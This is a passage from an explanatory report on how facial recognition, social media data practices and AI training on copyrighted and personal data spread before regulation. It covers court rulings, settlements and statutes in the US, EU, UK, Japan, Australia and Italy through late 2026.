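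The settlement gave people whose faces Clearview had collected without consent a financial interest in the company's growth, because their shares would be worth more as more police forces bought the product. It did not require Clearview to stop scraping.

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the settlement in July 2026. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the judges thought a representative of the nationwide class should have agreed to the deal before the lower court approved such "meager" benefits. People in Illinois could claim statutory damages that most other Americans could not, so the two groups had different interests. Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*, reported that the panel thought the deal served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance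 of a large payment. Clearview again faces the claims, but the court did not order the company to close its database.

### City bans and their exceptions

Some American cities stopped their police from using facial recognition. San Francisco passed the first ban in May 2019, and Oakland, Boston and others followed. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Cities could act because they control their own police departments and budgets, and most did not yet depend on the technology.

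A city's ban on facial recognition does not bind outside agencies. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run searches for them at least five times since the city's ban. A city council can also reverse a ban by majority vote. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, during a surge in murders, the city allowed its use in investigating violent crimes.

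The New Orleans council loosened its rules on police use of facial recognition in 2022, but the ordinance still did not allow officers to use live facial recognition as a general surveillance tool. Police began receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras in 2023, The Washington Post revealed in May 2025. This was the second time they had deployed facial recognition before the law allowed it. Council members were soon considering an ordinance to permit the alerts.

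Virginia loosened its restrictions even faster. From July 2021, its local police needed the legislature's approval before using facial recognition. A year later, a new law let them use it for listed purposes if the software scored at least 98% accuracy in federal tests, but still prohibited live tracking. The approval requirement gave legislators a chance to set an accuracy standard before local police resumed using the technology.

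### European rules on scraping and live scanning

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras, which is almost exactly Clearview's method. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but regulators would have the same difficulty collecting them from a company with no European assets.

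The Act also prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, but with three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, a country must first pass its own law allowing such use, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start at once but must request approval within 24 hours. These rules are much closer to what Big Brother Watch wants than the British plan is. The Act is more lenient about retrospective searches, in which police look for a suspect's face after the event. It regulates these as high-risk instead of prohibiting them.

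| Jurisdiction and practice | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| England and Wales: live police use | Accepted on conditions, with a statute promised |
| United Kingdom: Clearview | Refused by the regulator, with an appeal undecided |
| European Union: untargeted scraping | Refused, though many fines remain uncollected |
| European Union: live police use | Restricted |
| Illinois: Clearview | Restricted |
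| US federal agencies: use of Clearview | Accepted as it stood |
| San Francisco: use by city police | Refused |
| New Orleans: police use | Refused in 2020, restricted since 2022 |
| Virginia: use by local police | Refused without prior approval in 2021, accepted on conditions in 2022 |

The U.S. Congress has never passed a law specifically permitting federal agencies to search faces scraped from the internet, but they keep buying the service and Congress keeps funding the agencies. In September 2026, members reintroduced a bill for a moratorium on government use of facial recognition. Earlier versions, beginning in 2020, would have barred federal agencies from using it until Congress expressly authorized them to, and would have withheld some police grants from states and cities without similar limits. None of those passed, and the 2026 bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early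 January unless both houses approve it first.

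## Social platforms and the reopening of accepted practices

Clearview scraped many of its photographs from social platforms, which had been collecting personal data on a far larger scale. The platforms' central activity, hosting what users post, already had legal protection in the United States when they launched. Congress passed that protection in 1996, eight years before Facebook launched and nine years before YouTube, so this part of their business was not a case of deploying first and legalizing later.

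Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it in 1996 to reverse a New York court's decision from the year before. That court had held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards and so acted as a publisher. In 1997 a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to protect a company that had allegedly been slow to remove false posts after a complaint.

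The business built around the posts ran ahead of the law. Platforms recorded what people did on the platforms' own pages and on other companies' websites, and used those records to choose which advertisements each person saw, a practice called behavioral advertising. They also enrolled children, including many who were too young under the platforms' own rules.

### How the practices became normal

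The United States has no general federal privacy law, so collecting data on adults was largely unregulated rather than illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in privacy cases it mostly asked whether companies had kept their own promises. A company could collect almost anything if its privacy policy disclosed it. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American would need more than 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited.

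The FTC alleged in 2011 that Facebook had broken its promises by telling users they could keep information private and then making some of it public. Facebook settled without paying a fine, since the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. The company agreed to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings and to accept outside privacy assessments for 20 years.

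In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Most of them had never opened the personality quiz that collected it, but Facebook had allowed apps to take data from the friends of people who installed them. The FTC could now enforce its 2011 order, and in July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

The fine was 3% of Facebook's revenue from 2012 through 2018, which totaled about $167 billion over roughly the years the first order had been in force. The new order set up a privacy committee on the company's board and required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify compliance. It let the company keep collecting data and using it for advertising, which was part of the reason two of the five commissioners dissented. On the outcome scale, this was acceptance on conditions, and the conditions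 concerned compliance procedures and honesty more than the collection and use of data.

In 1998 Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a parent's consent before a service knowingly collects data from a child under 13. Most platforms set a minimum age of 13 and asked for a date of birth, so a child could get in by entering a false one. A service for a general audience broke the law only if it actually knew a user was under 13, which gave it a reason not to find out. Google and its subsidiary YouTube paid the FTC and New York State $170 million over children's data in 2019, but the knowledge standard and self-reported birth dates remained. Nearly 40% of children aged 8 to 12 used social media, according to a 2023 U.S. Surgeon General's advisory cited in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a ruling by New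 Mexico's First Judicial District Court against Facebook's parent company, Meta.

Thirteen, the cut-off age in a privacy statute, became the age at which children joined platforms built for adults, although no legislature had decided that this was safe.

European law was stricter, but regulators enforced it slowly. On the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the privacy group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept personalized advertising. Facebook had rewritten its terms to make the advertising part of its contract with users, which it argued made separate consent unnecessary. Ireland's regulator, which handled the case because Facebook's European headquarters is in Dublin, was inclined to accept this argument. Other European regulators overruled it, and in January 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €390 million, more than four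 and a half years after the complaint.

Meta then claimed a "legitimate interest" in the advertising. When European judges and regulators rejected that as well, Meta offered people a choice between accepting the advertising and paying a monthly fee. The advertising continued throughout these disputes, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the choice it had offered, under a newer law on large digital companies.

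### Zuboff's four stages

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, described a four-stage pattern in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). The first stage is incursion, in which a company takes data that nobody is defending and continues until it meets resistance. During habituation, lawsuits and inquiries drag on while people get used to the practice and come to depend on it. In adaptation, officials or the public force the company to respond, and it makes limited changes that address the immediate complaint. In redirection, the company seeks the same kind of data by a new method that looks compliant.

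Meta's three legal theories in Europe are a good example of adaptation and redirection. So is Beacon, a program Facebook launched in November 2007 that reported people's purchases on other websites to their friends. Users objected within weeks. Zuckerberg apologized and let people turn Beacon off, and Facebook closed it in 2009. In 2010 the company offered other websites a Like button, which sent Facebook a record of the pages that logged-in users visited, even if they never pressed the button.

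Habituation is the hardest stage to demonstrate, because people who have got used to a practice behave much like people who never minded it. A change Apple made in 2021 helps to distinguish the two. It began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most users refused, so they had evidently not agreed to tracking when they scrolled past privacy notices for years. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022, twice its FTC fine.

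The account fits the first two decades fairly well. But it describes a cycle in which the company always recovers, and it barely explains how a company might lose.

### Suing over the product instead of the posts

In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta on consecutive days. The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as KGM, testified that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that her addiction to social media had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers blamed features of the products: endless feeds, autoplaying videos, and notifications. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* that the jurors were told to ignore the content she had watched, because Section 230 shields the companies from liability for it.

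Meta pointed to KGM's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. But she had to prove only that it was a "substantial factor". Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her. The jury set damages at $6 million, half of it punitive, and held Meta responsible for 70%. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but the trial mattered as a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies appealed (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). Meta settled the second Los Angeles bellwether during jury selection, leaving Snap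 as the only defendant, as Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported.

New Mexico's First Judicial District Court explained in August why Section 230 does not always bar claims about design. A judge has to ask whether the duty the company allegedly breached comes from its role as a publisher. The court relied on several cases, including a 2021 appeal over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Snap could have met its duty by removing the filter, without editing anyone's posts.

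The distinction is less clear for an endless feed, which holds people's attention only if it has content. Meta can argue that deciding what order to show posts in, and when to stop, is part of publishing them. The New Mexico court rejected that kind of defense when it decided whether Meta was liable, but gave it considerable weight when it decided what Meta had to change.

The state sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. A jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that also covers polluting factories, and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment. The state had also asked for changes to the products.

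| Feature | What the court ordered for users under 18 in New Mexico |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, with exceptions such as messages from connected users |
| Counts of likes | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Total time | At most 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram |
| Recommending minors' accounts to adults they are not connected to | Prohibited |
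| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| Ranking of posts by algorithm | No change |

The court agreed that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations contribute to compulsive use. It did not restrict them because they determine how users see other people's posts, and restricting them might therefore violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. The court also reasoned that a restriction on Meta alone could send its users to rivals. The time limit is equivalent to three hours a day, so it will affect only heavy users.

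The evidence of harm was substantial but imperfect. Zachary Ward, an expert witness, estimated from a 2023 survey that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Ward adjusted for other differences that the survey recorded, but one cannot easily tell from a survey taken at one time whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers used it more. Another witness, Jean Twenge, cited studies that followed adolescents over time and experiments in which people reduced their use, which address this problem better.

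Ward's estimate also covered every platform. In a 2024 Pew survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 50% used Instagram. The judge reduced the fund to reflect Meta's market share and limited it to five years instead of the fifteen the state wanted. Meta said it would appeal, according to WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*.

### The states' settlement and New Mexico's $25 billion

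On August 26, 2026, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 48 states, agreeing to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and to add protections for minors, including default time limits. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*, reported that the deal needed a court's approval and did not end lawsuits by individuals and school districts. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B in landmark child safety* (2026) instead reported $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories.

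Meta would pay $1.8 billion a year under the settlement, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. It owes the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims*. That gives the states a reason to pursue both companies. Florida did not join because its attorney general thought the terms were too lenient.

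New Mexico also stayed out, and in October it won a much larger sum in a second case. Its attorney general had sued in 2021 over the company's statements about people's data after the Cambridge Analytica revelations, and about its handling of hate speech and misinformation. On September 25 a jury found 26 of 29 statements misleading. Jurors multiplied the statements by their expected audience in the state to get 43,899,720 violations. The average audience was therefore about 1.7 million people per statement, in a state with 2.1 million residents and 1.4 million active Facebook users.

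At $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $219.5 billion. On October 21, Judge Francis Mathew cut it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. According to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026), the judgment adds 15% interest a year until Meta pays. That would be $3.75 billion in the first year.

Meta said it expected to win on appeal, and its strongest ground is the way violations were counted. Jurors in the child-safety case were told to count young people who used the platform because they had not been properly informed of its risks, or who would have stayed away if informed. The October figure did not require proof that any particular person had seen a statement. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) quotes the law professor Eric Goldman asking how many times the same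 company can dupe one person. Counting each active Facebook user once would cap the penalty at $7 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion. If the state courts uphold the penalty, the company can still ask the U.S. Supreme Court to find it unconstitutionally excessive.

The 48 states had settled their own claims tied to Cambridge Analytica as part of the August deal, according to AFP's *Judge orders Meta to pay $25 bn to New Mexico* (2026). New Mexico may receive more than all of those states combined, or only a small fraction of what its judge awarded.

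### Australia closes the accounts

Australia went further than any American court by no longer letting a whole age group hold social media accounts. Since December 10, 2025, platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, X and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalty. The law covers only accounts, so a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without signing in.

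In January 2026 the Australian government reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15. The figure shows that the companies could find large numbers of young users once they faced fines. It is poor evidence of what children did next, because it includes duplicate and abandoned accounts and doesn't show how many children opened new accounts with a false age or moved to apps the law didn't cover. A better test would compare children's sleep, mood and time on these services before and after the ban.

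Checking ages near the cut-off is difficult. The New Mexico court concluded that Meta could fairly easily use a driver's license or years of online activity to tell whether a user was about 18, but that children of about 13 have few such records. COPPA, which is meant to protect children's privacy, also restricts collecting the data Meta would need to train software to recognize young children. This limited what the court could order to keep them off the platform.

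Other governments moved in the same direction. In November 2025, Denmark's government announced a plan for a minimum age of 15, and Malaysia's said it would bar under-16s from having accounts. In January 2026, France's National Assembly voted for a minimum age of 15, and in February Spain's prime minister proposed 16. These plans and votes will be comparable to Australia's law only once companies have to close accounts.

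### Why reversal was possible, and where it stopped

Much of the evidence of harm had existed inside Meta for years, whereas Collingridge expected such evidence to come too late. According to the New Mexico judgment, a 2018 internal report described autoplay, endless scroll and some notifications as "addictive-like". A 2019 internal study found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for abuse, belonged to teenagers. A 2020 presentation drew on nearly 80 of Meta's own studies to describe how novelty and reward drive teenagers' decisions. Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal research to The Wall Street Journal and the authorities in 2021, and lawsuits later forced the release of more.

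Such documents weakened the defense that harm to children was an unforeseeable side effect, and gave jurors firmer evidence than disputed statistics about adolescent depression.

Parents supplied the political pressure. Uber could mobilize adult riders and drivers, but teenagers can't vote, unlike their parents, some of whom had lost a child. Lori Schott of Colorado, whose daughter died by suicide at 18, attended the Los Angeles trial and called on Congress to act. A platform can't easily present a grieving mother as the ally of a rival industry, as Uber did with de Blasio.

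State attorneys general could act without waiting for a legislature. New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez complained that the state's 1967 Unfair Practices Act "was built for a totally different world" (News From The States), but its penalty clause mattered more than its age. Although a large user base makes a service politically difficult to ban, it also multiplies the fine under a statute that counts violations per person.

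The courts have been much less able to change the product. Judge Biedscheid called Meta's platforms a valuable service and wanted to abate the nuisance without making them unviable. Small businesses use them to find customers, and isolated people use them to find one another. This lock-in protected the core of the service even after a finding that the platforms harmed children. The judge repeatedly said that rules on age checks, autoplay and infinite scroll should cover the whole industry, and so should come from legislators or regulators.

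Money cannot recover the data that outside apps copied a decade ago or change KGM's childhood. The $25 billion penalty is for what Meta said about its data practices and does not itself restrict them. When Judge Mathew set the penalty in October, it was still undecided whether to order any change in the company's conduct.

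## AI training data and the law that followed the copying

Companies that build large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, spent years copying books, news, images and personal information before any American court had decided whether this was legal. During training, a model predicts the next word in billions of passages and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Training on more text usually improves the model, and finding every copyright owner and asking permission would have taken years.

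Much of the training data came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of billions of web pages, which includes newspaper articles, forum posts and people's names. Books were harder to collect in bulk, and some developers used pirate libraries. Meta disclosed in 2023 that it had trained its first LLaMA model partly on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site.

Federal judge William Alsup recounted in a June 2025 ruling that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. He quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It could therefore have obtained many books lawfully from the start, but it would have taken longer and the company would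 have had to pay for them.

### Why a book is hard to remove from a model

Training adjusts billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Each passage shifts many of them slightly, and later passages shift the same ones again, so nobody can identify which numbers came from one novel. Deleting the developer's copy of the novel doesn't change the model. The only sure way to remove the novel's influence is to retrain the model without it, so a deletion order that covers the model costs far more than one that covers only the files.

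Models also memorize some text. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives a much lower figure for ordinary use. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

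Both figures can be right. Cooper's team tested what the model contains by giving it the start of each excerpt and measuring whether it could continue. OpenAI's expert, working for one side in a lawsuit, examined what the chatbot had produced for users, so that figure better reflects how often readers get a copy from it.

Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model contains copies of its training data. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an "infringing copy" of photographs owned by the agency Getty Images, because the model did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of nine German songs, which the company's chatbot had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The evidence of memorization was stronger in the Munich case. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, a developer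 that deletes its training files may still have copies in its model.

### The American fair-use test

The United States has no statute on AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a doctrine in the Copyright Act of 1976 that allows some copying without permission. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief supporting OpenAI, sets out the four factors that a court must weigh together:

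1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The first and fourth factors usually matter most. Courts favor a "transformative" use, which has a new purpose or character and does not simply replace the original. Developers copy whole works, which normally counts against them under the third factor, but a transformative purpose can justify it. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan entire books for a search index that showed readers only short snippets.

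### Rulings on both sides

Two California judges applied the test to language models in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Alsup called training "transformative—spectacularly so" and ruled it fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan the books it had bought. But he held that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was a separate use and not a fair one, even if Anthropic later used some of the books for training.

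Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer but was much more sympathetic to authors. He thought a model could harm them by flooding the market with competing books, a theory known as market dilution. The thirteen authors who sued Meta lost because they offered little evidence of this harm, and he warned that his decision did not make Meta's training lawful in general. Both decisions depended on the evidence in each case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

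The disagreement matters most when a model's output copies nothing. Suppose a model writes a romance novel that shares no sentence with any existing book, and a reader buys it instead of one by a human author. Alsup compared this to the competition created by teaching schoolchildren to write well, which copyright law does not prevent. Chhabria thought the comparison failed because a teacher cannot produce countless competing books in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

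The only appeals court to have ruled on AI training sided with the copyright owner. The startup Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service, whose editors write short summaries of points of law, called headnotes. According to *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross got the material through another company, LegalEase, after being refused a license. In February 2025 a trial judge rejected Ross's fair-use defense, holding that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explained.

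The Third Circuit affirmed the judgment on September 29, 2026. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the court's holding that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them to build a competitor to Westlaw. Ross had closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, so the ruling came too late to affect its conduct.

Copyright owners and their critics disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, states the owners' view. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court did fair use a disservice. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's tool served the same customers as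 Westlaw for the same purpose, which is much harder to show for a general chatbot. The ruling doesn't bind courts in New York or California, where owners have brought the largest cases.

### Whether the copying was always lawful

The most important pending case is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by the Authors Guild, The New York Times and others. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). He had not ruled by early December.

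OpenAI maintains that it never needed permission to copy articles. It argues that a model learns patterns from the articles and does not reproduce them, so the copying serves a different purpose from journalism. A judge who agreed would be ruling that the 1976 Copyright Act had allowed the copying all along.

The publishers reply that OpenAI copied their work without a license and built products that compete with it. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the Times also argues that the California rulings don't apply, because the plaintiffs in those cases failed to show that the models' outputs competed with their books. The publishers deny giving an implied license, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

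A ruling for OpenAI would still count as legitimation, because the company deployed its models while the law was open to serious dispute. The court may also rule differently on different parts of the product. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question about this morning's news gives the reader a reason not to visit the newspaper's site, regardless of what the model was trained on.

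In September 2026, the Department of Justice sided with OpenAI on training, arguing that restricting it would threaten national security and help foreign competitors. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had made a similar argument to the government in 2025, warning that American companies could lose their lead to China. AI developers could appeal to a national government that already wanted their industry to grow, whereas Uber had to persuade city officials that riders would miss its service.

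The brief is only advisory, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), and it did not reflect a settled view across the government. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it surprised key agencies. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office had concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not.

### What Anthropic paid for

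Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books. He allowed their copyright owners to sue as a class, which greatly increased the possible damages. The law sets damages of $750 to $30,000 per work for ordinary infringement and up to $150,000 for willful infringement. For the 482,460 books eventually covered, the total could have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) approved the deal on July 20. The settlement required the destruction of the pirated copies but not of the models. Some authors had asked for the models to be deleted, but the judge held that this was beyond the scope of the settlement. Anthropic stated that neither of the two pirate libraries in the case had been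 in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

The settlement money was for piracy, because Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use. But the authors released Anthropic from all claims over its past copying of the listed books, including copying for training. They kept their claims over model output and over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's training ruling in this case.

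Owners had claimed 91% of the books by April 2026, a very high rate for a class action. The payments are less generous than they first seem, because authors whose publishing contracts are still in force generally split the money equally with their publishers. Many authors got nothing because nobody had registered their copyrights in time. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes these complaints and reports that several appeals followed the approval, including two by law firms over fees and one by a class member unhappy with the payments. About 100 authors and publishers left the class and sued separately.

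*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) examines 43 disputes in which people challenged AI systems and finds that their success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. Writers who sued Anthropic won a large but partial victory, since the company remained free to train on books it buys.

### A deterrent or a price

In September 2025, days before the settlement's size became public, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, and said its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. The settlement was a serious expense but no threat to the business, equal to about 0.8% of the company's value, 12% of the new funding, or 30% of a year's revenue.

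The payment looks larger when compared with the cost of buying the books. Divided among seven million pirated copies, it comes to about $214 each, far more than most books cost new. A company that expected to pay that much would have bought the books instead. The settlement therefore probably deters other developers from using pirate libraries, but it gives them little reason to stop training on copyrighted books.

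Even that deterrent is weaker for a young company. When Anthropic began downloading pirated books in 2021, it had raised only about $124 million, and a $1.5 billion settlement would have ruined it. The settlement came four years later, when the company could afford it. A startup that fails before then pays little or nothing. The expected penalty F in the earlier formula for launching or asking is therefore much smaller than the eventual settlement.

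The Times case could be more expensive. The news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo. Damages for all of them would be $8.1 billion at the $750 minimum for ordinary infringement, and $32.4 billion at the price Anthropic paid per work. Sums this large might make a court hesitate to find infringement after the fact, and they give both sides a reason to settle.

### Statutes on text and data mining

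Japan and the European Union passed copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers who trained models under these laws could argue that they already had permission. However, the lawmakers who wrote the exceptions had been thinking mainly about research and data analysis, not software that writes articles.

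Japan's exception is the broader of the two. A 2018 amendment to its Copyright Act lets anyone, including companies, use a work for data analysis or any other purpose that does not involve enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Owners cannot opt out, but the exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm their interests. Under 2024 government guidance, it also does not cover training a model if even part of the aim is to reproduce the creative expression of particular works.

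The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organizations and cultural institutions mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects. Anyone else may mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

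An opt-out does little for an owner who learns about the copying afterward. A newspaper that blocked AI companies in 2023 could keep its new articles out of later models, but could not remove its old ones from existing models. The scope of the exception is also uncertain. The Munich court held that the exception did not cover song lyrics memorized by OpenAI's models, because storing lyrics in a model goes beyond analyzing them.

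Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only noncommercial research. In 2022 the government proposed to allow mining for any purpose, but it dropped the plan after musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected. In December 2024 a new government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Most respondents to its consultation wanted developers to obtain licenses in every case, and by March 2026 ministers no longer had a preferred option. The delay has not kept British work out of models, because developers can train them abroad. Getty dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion partly for that reason.

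### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Copyright exceptions do not settle whether a developer may use personal data, which includes public facts about named people. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a temporary order against ChatGPT. The authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data on a large scale to train its models, had not told those people about the collection, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

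The service returned on April 28. OpenAI had published more information about its training data, added a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. The regulator had stopped a widely used product within months of its launch, but it accepted changes that OpenAI could make in four weeks and did not require the company to retrain its models without Italians' data.

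In December 2024 Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly twenty times the company's revenue in Italy during the period concerned. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026.

Other decisions also favored developers. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users, who could object to this use. The court provisionally accepted that Meta had a "legitimate interest" in the training, a legal ground that European judges and regulators had rejected for the company's personalized advertising.

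In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this reasoning into the GDPR. The change would state that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, subject to safeguards and people's right to object. It was still a proposal in June 2026, according to Snow's *Nobody is governing AI* (2026). The proposal was separate from the amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act that summer. If it passes, the EU will have changed its data law years after developers trained their first large models on Europeans' data.

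| Practice | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States: training on purchased books | Accepted by one trial court |
| United States: keeping a library of pirated books | Refused by the same court, then settled |
| United States: training a direct competitor to Westlaw | Refused on appeal |
| United States: training on news articles | Undecided |
| European Union: commercial text and data mining | Accepted on conditions, with its use for generative AI in dispute |
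| Japan: training for data analysis | Accepted in advance, with limits |
| Britain: commercial training without a license | Unresolved |
| Italy: ChatGPT's use of personal data | Suspended in 2023, then accepted on conditions |

### Paying for licenses

AI companies now pay for some of the material they use. OpenAI signed a licensing agreement with the Associated Press in July 2023, and its 2024 deal with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. The publisher HarperCollins offered some authors a three-year license for an AI company to train on their books. The fee was $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher, which is more than Anthropic paid in compensation for each book it pirated.

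Authors can cite these deals to show that developers could have asked and paid. The deals may also strengthen their case under the fourth fair-use factor, because unlicensed training costs them license fees in an existing market. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected that argument. An author loses a license fee only if the developer needed a license, which is what the court has to decide. The trial judge in the Ross case, however, accepted the argument.

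Developers can say that they are paying for something other than the right to train. The Department of Justice points out that publishers can sell access to real-time, paywalled and proprietary material whether or not training is fair use. A company might also pay to avoid a lawsuit. A contract that covers both training and the display of current articles doesn't show how much of the price was for training.

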